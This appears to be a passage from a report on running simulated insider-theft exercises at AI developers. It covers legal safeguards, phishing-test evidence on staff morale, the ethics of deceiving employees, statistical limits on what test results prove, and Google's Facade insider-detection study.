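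In Britain, dismissing someone for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, no matter how short a time they have worked there. The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A tester who reads the reporting inbox could break that confidentiality even if nobody acts on what the tester reads.

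### Clauses for the rules of engagement

Besides the practical terms, such as dates and allowed techniques, the written rules need clauses that deal with these legal risks:

1. A named officer with authority over the systems lists every account, password, data store and door that the tester may try. A valid login alone is not enough under California's section 502 or in Britain after *Allison*.
2. The landlord, cloud provider and any affected partner consent in writing, and anything whose owner has not signed is out of bounds. This guards against a dispute like the one in Iowa.
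3. The company promises to confirm the authorisation to police and prosecutors at any hour, and to pay for the testers' lawyers if an officer arrests them anyway.
4. Testers carry no working microphone and record no conversation without everyone's consent, because of the Wiretap Act and California's section 632.
5. Testers never pose as a real person, a government official, a journalist, a lawyer or a union organiser. Some of these disguises may be crimes, and others could discourage protected reports.
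6. The control team stops any investigation before someone proposes a lie-detector test, since the exception for theft probably does not cover a staged one.
7. The exercise uses only monitoring that staff already know about. In Europe, the company completes its privacy assessment and any works-council agreement first.
8. Nobody faces discipline for failing, and a separate team handles any real misconduct. This avoids most claims for unfair dismissal.
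9. The company selects people by their job and access, and a lawyer reviews the list for discrimination by national origin or citizenship.
10. A tester who reaches a real asset stops without reading or copying it and calls the control team. A lawyer then checks export rules, customer contracts and any duty to report a breach.
11. Complaint files, reporting channels, legal advice and union discussions are off limits. A tester who opens one by mistake closes it and tells an outside lawyer, without telling managers who was involved.
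12. The report gives totals without names and goes to someone with the budget to fix what it describes, because a record of ignored weaknesses could help a thief's defence.

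## What do these tests do to morale and trust, and when are they ethical?

A legal exercise can still leave employees feeling that their employer tricked them. Hardly any studies measure how simulated insider exercises affect staff, so the evidence has to come from research on simulated phishing, workplace monitoring and police integrity tests.

Most of the evidence on how these tests affect morale and trust comes from phishing tests, which usually end in a short lesson for anyone who clicks. Phishing tests are similar to a staged approach by a fake recruiter but milder, because an email deceives someone for a few seconds, while a recruiter might deceive them for weeks.

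### Do phishing tests make staff more careful?

In the best-known field study, training seemed to make employees more likely to click on phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large Swiss company, which sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. A random half saw a training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), and the other half clicked on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks).

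One possible reason is that the training page falsely reassured people. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 people contacted completed it.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which found a small benefit from training. It tested 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian medical centre, over eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson after a click, and a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the fifth. The wording of the email mattered much more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

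An improvement of 1.7 percentage points does little against an attacker who can write to many people. If a spy emails 50 employees who each independently have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%.

Newer studies have produced different results. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training, and found no significant effect on clicking or reporting. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, and with click rates around 10%, a difference of two or three percentage points could easily go undetected in a group that small. The result is therefore compatible with the small benefit found at UC San Diego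 Health.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports much more positive results. It followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year, and the share of successful phishing attempts nearly halved within six months. But this drop does not by itself show that the training worked, because the study used 31 different emails and, as the vacation email shows, a change of subject alone can substantially change the failure rate.

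The most recent study suggests that failing a test may make people more likely to fail the next one. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns of test emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of this gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking than others. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that a click and the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

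The study offers a possible explanation, which is that staff learn that clicking has no consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion or told people clearly how to report. But everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the study cannot separate the lesson's effect from that of making a harmless mistake.

Where tests do help, they may work mainly as reminders. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three test emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees. Among people who fell for at least one, 7.9% of an untrained control group (about ten people) fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw a training page (about one person) and 1.5% of those who got only an email warning of compulsory training if they failed again (about two people). These numbers are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the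 warning worked about as well as the lesson, and most of the employees interviewed had not read the lesson.

An AI developer should therefore justify a staged approach by what the company learns about its defences, rather than by claiming that people who are fooled will learn from it. If the company mainly wants to remind staff that hostile recruiters exist, it can tell them directly.

### What do they do to trust?

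These trials counted clicks and reports, which reveal little about how staff felt. The 2024 study also included interviews with 25 employees. Most were positive about the tests, including one who said "I take it sporty", but a minority were upset. Lain and colleagues advise caution about this result because the 25 were volunteers from about 200 people invited, and their company had run such tests for years.

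After the study, the company explained it to participants by email and gave them 60 days to withdraw their data. Only 14 of more than 4,500 did so. This suggests that few objected strongly, although many may not have read the email.

Other evidence is less reassuring. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) cites a 2014 study by Caputo and colleagues in which most employees felt shocked, surprised or even angry at themselves when they learned they had failed. It warns that reprimanding them could damage their trust in the employer, and that some will be angry about being deceived.

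Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), by one of the company's security managers, compares today's phishing tests with early fire tests, which surprised people instead of teaching them the way out. It recommends announced drills, in which an email labelled as a test asks the reader to practise reporting it. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, not a measured result. An announced drill can show whether people know how to report an attack and whether the report reaches someone, but not whether anyone would notice a real attack.

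The main practical danger is that staff who resent the security team will stop reporting things to it. In the earlier example of a recruiter who approaches one employee after another, 30% of staff reported the approach and 5% helped, so 86% of the time the company heard about the recruiter before anyone helped. If a badly received test reduced helping to 4% but halved reporting to 15%, that figure would fall to 79%.

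Some evidence weighs against this worry. At the Swiss company, employees kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate throughout the 15 months of tests, and those who got positive feedback on a report were more likely to report again. But the company's test emails were fairly ordinary. It planned another that imitated fraud by a chief executive, and cancelled it after it caused confusion.

### The bonus that GoDaddy did not pay

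On 14 December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy emailed employees to thank them for a record year and offer a $650 holiday bonus. To claim it, they had to fill in their details by that Friday. Two days later, about 500 of them learned that the offer was a phishing test, that they had failed, and that they had to retake a training course, as The Copper Courier (2020) reported.

GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people that year and had already told staff they would get no bonus, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing* (2020). Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper group, had apologised for a very similar test in September.

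GoDaddy had good reason to test its employees. According to *GoDaddy Employees Used in Attacks on Multiple Cryptocurrency Services*, a post on an ICANN mailing list, KrebsOnSecurity had reported in November that scammers redirected email and web traffic from several cryptocurrency platforms by tricking some GoDaddy employees. But a test email about a parcel or a password would have tested much the same habits without exploiting employees' money worries.

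GoDaddy apologised to upset employees and said it should be more sensitive. Its chief executive, Aman Bhutani, held a video meeting at which the test drew the most questions, according to The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy CEO Acknowledged Phishing Test Hit ‘Raw Nerve’ in Town Hall*. Bhutani refused to pay the bonus. He expected the security team to find a better way to run tests but would not require it to get approval from senior managers, who had not known about this one.

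That last decision seems mistaken. A security team judges a test email partly by how convincing it is, so someone else needs to consider how it will feel to an employee who believes it. One reviewer from human resources would probably have stopped the bonus email. When an employee asked how the company would repair the damage to trust, Bhutani replied that he did not think there had been any, but he had no obvious way of knowing.

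### The Ebola case that did not exist

On 18 August 2024, staff at the University of California, Santa Cruz received an "Emergency Notification" that an employee back from South Africa had Ebola. The university's information security team had sent it as a phishing test. The health centre published a correction, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), the same day. According to Lookout Santa Cruz, the chief information security officer apologised the next day for causing panic, for possibly "undermining trust in public health messaging" and for spreading harmful information about South Africa.

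Alicia Riley, a sociologist there who teaches about Ebola, believed the email at first, then grew suspicious, checked with colleagues and reported it, just as a security team would want. The reply began "Good news" and congratulated her on spotting a simulation. She was furious and wrote back to complain, but a test that counts only the people who click would record her as a success.

A story is not suitable for a test just because criminals use it, since criminals do not care what happens to people who believe them. Hughey (2024), in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, told staff that the university's test was based on a real incident, and UCLA's *Important: Ebola Case Linked to Your Class* describes a real phishing email that claimed a student had the virus. Even so, a false health alert makes staff less likely to believe a real one in an emergency. For the same reason, an AI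 developer should not send its staff a fake warning about a dangerous model.

Hughey wrote that the university's IT division was reviewing its processes and that a working group was looking for ways to educate staff. Neither Santa Cruz nor GoDaddy seems to have published a specific new rule about which subjects are off limits.

### Does monitoring make people break more rules?

Insider exercises often lead to more monitoring, because a company that misses a simulated theft will want to catch the next one. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2023) found that monitoring can backfire. In its survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks or stealing office equipment. The survey cannot show which caused which, since managers may watch people more closely where more is stolen.

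The researchers therefore ran an experiment with about 200 other employees, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored half cheated more. They suggest this is because people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought they were being treated fairly. These findings may not apply to insider threats at AI developers, because cheating on a short task is very different from stealing model weights.

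A wider review suggests that the average effect is small. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found a correlation of 0.09 between electronic monitoring and misconduct, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction. By contrast, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) found that theft fell and sales rose after 392 American restaurants installed software that flagged suspicious transactions. But that software relied on sales records, and a researcher who memorises an idea leaves no comparable record.

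Monitoring probably does not turn many honest people into thieves, but it still has downsides that a company should consider when deciding how to respond to a failed exercise. Removing one unneeded permission may annoy people less than recording everyone's screen.

### Can a company reduce the risk by treating people well?

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that security programmes rely too heavily on restriction and punishment. They examined three alternatives: making work engaging, helping colleagues form good relationships, and making employees feel that the organisation supports them. Organisational support seemed to matter most. In practice, this includes fair pay decisions, help with personal difficulties and managers who respond to complaints.

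The idea is plausible, because many insiders who do harm have a grievance. But the evidence is thin, coming from a few past incidents and a small survey of organisations that already took insider threats seriously, so it may not apply to other employers. The survey also found a correlation that could arise because organisations become colder towards their staff after a theft. And kindness is unlikely to dissuade someone whom a foreign intelligence service trained before they applied for the job.

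For an insider exercise, the useful lesson is that goodwill is itself a security measure. A harsh exercise uses some of it up.

### What do research ethics require?

Psychologists' rules for deceiving people in experiments are a reasonable starting point for companies, although they do not normally bind a firm that tests its own security. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study has significant value and no honest method would work. It forbids deceiving people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

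The US rules for federally funded research let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impractical without a waiver, and waiving consent does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Participants should get an explanation afterwards where appropriate.

Resnik and Finn applied similar principles to phishing in *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018). They think researchers can ethically send deceptive emails without individual consent if they keep the risks low, protect people's privacy, let them opt out before the study begins and debrief them.

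Published phishing studies have not always met these conditions. In the 15-month Swiss study, the company neither asked for consent nor debriefed participants. UC San Diego Health told staff that it ran phishing tests, but not when, and gave those who clicked no explanation beyond the lesson. The 2024 study came closer because an ethics board approved it and participants got a debriefing email and 60 days to withdraw.

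#### Consent to a kind of test

People can agree in advance to a kind of surprise test without knowing the day, which would spoil it. In a January 2023 notice, *Campuswide Expansion of Simulated Phishing Campaigns*, UC San Diego told all academics and staff that they would start receiving mock phishing emails that month. The notice didn't amount to consent, because it came from the employer and the plan was already settled, but it at least gave people a chance to object.

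Before an exercise in which someone approaches employees under a cover story, an AI developer could describe the kinds of story it might use and let employees opt out through someone outside their management. Some employees will not feel free to opt out, especially if their right to stay in the country depends on the job, so the company should not record who opted out anywhere a manager can see. Opt-outs make the results less representative, and a real spy might well opt out, but these drawbacks are tolerable because the test is meant to measure how well people report approaches, and the ordinary controls still apply to everyone.

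An employee who plays the thief should always be a volunteer who can stop at any time without giving a reason.

#### How much deception?

Requiring a good reason for deception would rule out many deceptive tests. Checking what an account can open requires no deception, and testing whether security staff notice a theft requires secrecy but no lies to the engineers. Only tests of how people treat a stranger or a trusted colleague require someone to lie.

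If a test requires lying to employees, the lie should be an ordinary one. A fake recruiter with a routine job offer tests the same thing as one who claims to have a cure for the employee's sick parent. The GoDaddy and Santa Cruz emails failed this standard because they exploited need and fear.

#### Debriefing

A long exercise makes prompt debriefing difficult. If a tester fools an engineer in the first week of a 12-week test and the company explains immediately, the engineer may tell the whole office. If the company waits until the end, the engineer may spend 11 weeks worrying about having leaked something. A company can mostly avoid both problems by making all its staged approaches within two or three days and then debriefing everyone.

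The company should debrief people who passed, like Riley, as well as people who failed and anyone whom colleagues suspected. It should explain what it wanted to learn, who knows the individual results and how to complain. The New York police, by contrast, prefer that officers who pass a test never learn of it. This helps to deter misconduct but leaves officers unsure when they are being tested.

#### Who sees the results?

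Berkeley Lab's staff page *Simulated Phishing* promises that individual results will stay within the security team and will never be used to judge anyone's performance. UC San Diego Health gave its employees a similar assurance about their jobs. In the 2024 Swiss study, however, the company also sent the warning emails to the employee's manager, so that the manager could check that the employee took the training. As a result, the person who decides on promotions learned of the mistake.

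Berkeley Lab's promise works well for phishing but is weaker for an insider exercise, because the security team decides which employees look suspicious. If the team knows that an engineer gave a planted detail to a fake recruiter, it may be hard for them to forget this when an alert next involves that engineer. This is another reason for outside testers to pass on only the totals.

#### Is the burden proportionate?

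Whether a test is justified depends on how much it reduces the chance of a theft, compared with the burden it imposes. Losing a frontier model's weights could do enormous harm, but that does not justify a cruel test that teaches the company nothing new.

For example, if staff have no easy way to report a suspicious recruiter, the company should set one up before it tests them with a fake recruiter, because it can already predict that few would report the approach.

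### Why suspicion costs more at an AI developer

AI researchers are used to discussing ideas openly, including with people at other companies. If they think any curious stranger might be a tester, they may guard secrets more carefully, as intended, but also become less willing to discuss published work or help a new colleague. A tester who approaches staff from outside the company probably does less of this damage than one who poses as a colleague.

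Many of these researchers are foreigners. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. They have reason to be nervous after a series of federal prosecutions over links with China. When Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after those prosecutions, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Respondents may have been more worried than average, and prosecutions are far more frightening than a company's test. But if several good researchers leave a company because they feel like suspects, it also loses their know-how, perhaps to a competitor.

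Choosing targets by their access, as the law already encourages, will not entirely solve this. A Chinese engineer who is approached as part of an exercise cannot see who else was approached. The company could help by publishing how it chose its targets and, after the exercise, how many people it approached in each kind of job.

Staff who worry about the safety of their employer's models may see an exercise as a way to catch critics. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk. Disputes over confidentiality have continued. On 2 October 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information.

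An insider exercise soon after such dismissals would be badly timed, whether or not they were justified. Employees could easily take it for a hunt for leakers, and no debriefing would convince all of them otherwise. A company in this position could test its access controls quietly and postpone anything that involves approaching staff. Before the exercise starts, it could also show the rules of engagement to an employee whom the safety researchers trust.

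### A real theft also harms staff

Supporters of these exercises can fairly reply that workplaces without them have suspicion too. After a real theft, investigators search people's devices and question their friends, and the company often restricts everyone's access in a hurry. If the allegations about the recorder at OpenAI are true, it captured employees' private conversations. Real phishing also hurts staff. In one wave at UC Santa Cruz, attackers took over more than 300 accounts, according to the university's *Phishing attacks targeting UCSC employees and students*.

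This is a strong argument for testing, but it applies only to tests that make a theft less likely and does not help much in choosing between them. If two designs would find the same weakness, the company should use the one that is easier on its staff. No study has compared how the designs affect staff, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Design | Who is deceived | Likely burden | What would lighten it |
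|---|---|---|---|
| Announced drill | Nobody | Very low | Keeping it short |
| Hired tester with an invented employee's account | Security staff, and anyone the tester talks to | Low | Few conversations with other staff |
| Hired tester with a real employee's account | The same people | Moderate, mostly for the account's owner | The owner's free consent, and quick correction of any suspicion |
| Planted applicant | Recruiters | Low to moderate | Treating a miss as a fault in the process |
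| Staged approach | The employees approached | Moderate, and higher the longer it lasts | An opt-out, a dull cover story and debriefing within days |
| Trusted employee as the insider | Friends and close colleagues | Moderate to high | A volunteer, and an explanation in person |
| Staged temptation | The person tempted | High, since it can end a career | Using it only to investigate a specific suspicion |

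A sensible developer would start near the top of the table and move down only when it has a question it cannot answer with the gentler designs. At most companies, a tester with an invented account will probably find enough problems to occupy the security team for a year.

Any developer that runs an exercise could also measure its effect on morale. It could send staff a short anonymous survey before and after, asking whether they trust the security team and would report a worrying approach, and ask the same questions at an office not involved in the exercise. It could then count genuine reports of suspicious activity over the following months to see whether people still come forward. This would cost very little compared with the exercise, and publishing the results would give other companies better evidence than a decade of phishing tests has provided.

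## How much does a test result prove, and do results from other industries carry over?

If a tester gets a copy of the dummy weights off the network, the company knows that such a theft is possible, at least for someone with that tester's access and help. If the tester fails, the company learns much less, because a different tester might have succeeded. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this is true throughout computer security, because a theft shows that a system is insecure but no observation can show that it is secure. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not prove that short passwords are safe.

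The asymmetry also makes security measures easier to add than to remove. A company adds a rule when a tester gets through, but it has no reason to drop one when a tester fails, because the dropped rule might have stopped a different thief. To keep rules from piling up, a company that runs an exercise every year should also ask its researchers which ones waste their time.

### What ten catches prove

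Repeated tests can still put a ceiling on how often a company misses insiders. Suppose it misses a fraction *m* of all attempts. If the attempts are independent and comparable, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Medical researchers use the same formula when a small trial produces no serious side effects, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains.

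| Attempts, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten catches in a row are limited evidence, because a company that misses a quarter of all insiders would still have about a 6% chance of achieving them. When a company has caught every insider in *n* tests, a popular shortcut, 3 ÷ *n*, estimates the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives this shortcut only for more than 30 trials. For ten tests, the shortcut gives 30% and the exact formula gives about 26%, so a company with few tests should use the exact formula.

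The bound is a worst case, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend starting from what people already know and updating it with the results. After only ten trials, the starting assumption matters a great deal. Their 95% limit ranged from almost zero to 24%, depending on which supposedly neutral assumption they chose.

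They also show that a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate can mislead. One researcher's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the worst-case false-positive rate and 5.3% using their best estimate. A security team that assumes a worst-case rate of false alarms could likewise underestimate the chance that an alert is real and dismiss one it should investigate.

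For model weights, the miss rate matters more when many people have access. Sella Nevo of RAND told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that no chief executive has 50 employees who are each at least 98% certain not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that at least one of them steals the weights is about 64%. If the company stops some of these thefts and misses a fraction *m*, the chance of losing the weights is:

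1 − (1 − 0.02*m*)⁵⁰

With a miss rate of 26%, the worst case after ten catches, this is 23%. After 59 catches, the worst case falls to about 5%, but cutting access from 50 people to ten achieves about the same reduction without further tests. The 2% is only an illustration, but the comparison suggests that a company with a long access list should shorten it before paying for dozens of exercises.

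### Fifteen volunteers at Google

Google has published a result from an exercise in which its own staff played insiders. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Google has used since 2018 to look for insider threats. The software scores how unusual it is for a person to open a document, query a database or use an internal website, given their role, their team and the people they meet.

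Fifteen full-time employees, most of them software engineers, used their own accounts to try to get sensitive information and kept a record of what they did. Google told them not to take any data out of the company. The researchers then calculated that if analysts had investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen.

Finding even three is an achievement in a company with more than 100,000 employees, where ten investigations a day cover less than 0.01% of staff. The calculation is generous in assuming that analysts recognise every insider they investigate. But it understates Google's overall chance of catching an insider, because Facade is only one of the company's defences. The volunteers took no data out, so software that watches for data leaving could not have caught them.

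Kantchelian and colleagues write that Facade cannot detect someone who misuses files directly related to their own work, and that Google relies on other defences for this. Much of what Linwei Ding copied from Google was material he needed for his job, so his copying may have been the kind of misuse that Facade cannot detect.

The fifteen attempts were not independent. Up to four volunteers worked on each scenario, Google encouraged them to collaborate, and there were only four targets. If Google had caught all fifteen, the formula would give an upper bound of 18% when counting them as fifteen separate attempts, but 53% when counting them as four. The right bound would probably be closer to 53%.

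Most exercises have similar problems. Staff who have just caught one tester are more alert to the next, and two testers from the same firm may use the same tricks. A server that cuts off one account at its monthly quota will cut off the next one too, so the company learns little by repeating the attempt 59 times. It would learn more by trying different routes, such as using two accounts together. The formula works best for tests of people, such as whether different colleagues question a stranger on different days.

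### Which way do the differences push the result?

A tester usually has a few weeks, while a real insider may have years. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a Carnegie Mellon University report, examined 80 fraud cases, mostly in American finance and mostly by insiders. On average, the insiders had worked for the organisation for over five years before they began, and the organisation took almost 32 months to notice. Because testers have less time, they have to take more each day and are easier to spot, which makes the company look safer than it is. However, an insider who steals slowly also gives colleagues more chances to notice, so a company that misses a tester for 12 weeks might still catch a real insider in the second year.

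Because testers lack a real motive, exercises also tend to make the company look more secure than it is. A tester stops when the contract ends, and an exercise cannot safely imitate a threat to someone's family. In a study of 23 large heists that Camp and Williams describe in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, coerced staff were the most common kind of inside help.

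An exercise can also make a company look weaker than it is. Fear of prison stops some employees from stealing, and an exercise cannot count the thefts this prevents. Real insiders also behave in ways that colleagues can notice. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Department of Defense. At least 21 of them had told someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler what they were doing. A professional tester does not confide in a friend or come to work looking frightened, so colleagues have less to notice.

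Professional testers may also be more skilled than most insiders. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), another Carnegie Mellon report, examined 29 thefts of intellectual property for foreign beneficiaries. Where the method was known, no insider had used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. Most had an authorised account, and many simply copied files or emailed them out, often shortly before resigning. If testers steal a company's dummy weights through ingenious hacking, the company may therefore be safer from ordinary employees than the result suggests. This is less reassuring if the company is worried about a foreign state, because in six of the 29 cases a foreign organisation made the first contact and gave the insider money or technical help.

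Using hired testers makes a company look safer than it is, because they know less about it than its staff do. Warning the defenders has the same effect, as at Y-12, where guards saw simulations of the mock attacks beforehand. Safety limits on the test can bias the result in either direction. A ban on bribery makes the company look safer by removing a route that a real thief could use. Google looked weaker than it was because its rule against taking data out removed a stage at which it might have caught the volunteers.

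Finally, companies choose what to test and what to publish. A manager who wants a good result can pick a well-guarded system, while a security team that wants a larger budget can pick a weak one. Companies also have a reason to keep embarrassing results private. Government auditors have less reason to, because their job is to find faults. A reader who compared auditors' reports with companies' announcements might wrongly conclude that federal agencies are much worse at security than businesses.

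These biases do not cancel out neatly, and nobody has measured them. A company that catches its testers should probably assume that a patient insider who knows the company well would do better than the testers did.

### What can other evidence add?

A permission audit is better than an exercise at showing how many people could steal something, because it can check every account, while a tester tries one or two. But an audit may miss indirect routes, such as the passwords that government testers found in an open shared folder, and it cannot show whether anyone would notice a theft.

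A company can run more tests from a single exercise by replaying the recorded activity through its monitoring software. Google replayed its volunteers' activity through versions of Facade trained up to a year earlier, and the older versions did about as well at the strictest alert settings. The researchers also added copies of the attack to the training data, labelled as normal work, to test whether past misuse could make the software miss similar activity. Facade still found some of the activity when the data contained a few copies, but did worse than chance with 256 or more. These tests would be impractical with live volunteers. However, replaying a recording doesn't test how colleagues would respond, or how the insider would react to being noticed.

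Invented logs provide weaker evidence. *Chimera* (2025), which uses AI agents to simulate insiders, criticises existing datasets because their designers invented both the normal behaviour and the attacks. Real employees are less predictable, so software tested on invented logs will probably raise more false alarms in real use. Kantchelian and colleagues note that at a company that logs 10 million events a day, even a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alerts daily. Published systems often have rates of around 1%, which would produce 100,000.

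Studies of real cases show how actual insiders behaved, which an exercise cannot. Jaros and colleagues examined 83 Defense Department cases. In 32 of them, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those 32, someone reported it. The study does not count how cases first came to light, so it is unclear whether those reports led to the arrests. Only nine of the 83 insiders seem to have sought out a job in order to steal. Because most turned after they were hired, Jaros and colleagues conclude that background checks are just a start.

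Cummings and colleagues counted how insider frauds were detected. Where they knew the method, audits had found 41% of the cases, other non-technical means, such as complaints from customers or suspicious colleagues, had found 39%, and software had found only 6%. The last figure can't be used as the rate at which software catches insiders because, as the researchers point out, software may have stopped other frauds so early that they never became criminal cases.

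Unlike an exercise, these studies all leave out insiders who were never caught or prosecuted. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study*, which examined sabotage, lists reasons employers may not report an attack, including weak evidence and fear of bad publicity. The Defense Department cases may also over-represent people who were easy to convict, since 28 of the 83 had been in contact with an undercover agent or informant.

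### Do the results carry over to AI developers?

Nuclear security specialists have few public cases of their own, so they have borrowed lessons from casinos and drug companies. Camp and Williams say these lessons have an important limit, because a casino can tolerate small thefts if preventing them would cost more than it saves, but a nuclear site cannot. They suggest learning from counterintelligence instead, partly because the United States has had more than 150 espionage cases since 1947.

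Model weights resemble nuclear material in that a single theft could be disastrous. But nuclear material is physical, relatively few people handle it, and staff can count what is left. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Banks also have an advantage over AI developers in detecting theft. Customers detected 30% of the frauds that Cummings and colleagues studied, sometimes because they noticed that their money was missing. Copying weights causes no such loss for anyone to notice.

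Algorithmic insights are more like the secrets that spies steal. In ten of the 45 Defense Department cases where the method was known, people memorised information instead of carrying anything out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one training recipe may exist in code, in documents and in its developers' heads, and that many engineers need to know a technique to apply it. If a rival later uses the same idea, the company may not know whether someone leaked it or the rival found it independently.

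Some insights also lose their value within weeks. An exercise involving one of these should therefore test whether the company can prevent a leak, because catching the culprit three months later would protect very little.

Research staff also change projects often and have good reasons to read other teams' work. A researcher who opens an unfamiliar folder may just be curious, whereas entering a nuclear vault without a task there is clearly odd, so monitoring is likely to raise more false alarms at an AI developer than at a nuclear site. Google's results are somewhat reassuring, because a year-old version of Facade still worked despite reorganisations and new projects. But Google is very large, and a system like Facade would have less of a pattern to learn from at a small laboratory where everyone works on the same model.

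| Finding from other industries | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Many people have more access than they need | Carries over, and a permission audit can check it | Carries over partly, because many researchers do need broad access |
| Staff ignore alerts, especially after many false ones | Carries over | Carries over where there is anything to trigger an alert |
| Colleagues fail to question or report odd behaviour | Carries over | Carries over, and matters more because software sees less |
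| Defenders find out about a test in advance | Carries over | Carries over |
| A second person can prevent misuse | Carries over to copying and exports, unless the two collude | Mostly does not, since nobody can supervise what a colleague remembers |
| Inventories, seals and exit detectors can reveal a theft | Does not carry over, though a company can measure the data leaving its servers | Does not carry over |
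| Success rates, such as guards finding about half of prohibited items | Do not carry over | Do not carry over |

Findings about people and permissions are the most likely to carry over to AI developers, because similar failures appeared in organisations as different as hospitals, banks and a nuclear weapons plant. Those failures probably have more to do with busy people and old accounts than with what the organisation was protecting. Success rates depend on details such as the size of a knife or the layout of an entrance, so they are almost no help in predicting whether a researcher would question a colleague who asked for an unusual export.

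An AI developer can test its technical controls more cheaply than a nuclear site can. Live tests at Y-12 cost at least $50,000 each, whereas a developer can automate many of its attempts to move a dummy file, so it could afford to try hundreds of different routes past those controls. It could not test its staff that often, because they would soon recognise the tests and grow tired of them, so it will still have much less evidence about people than about software.
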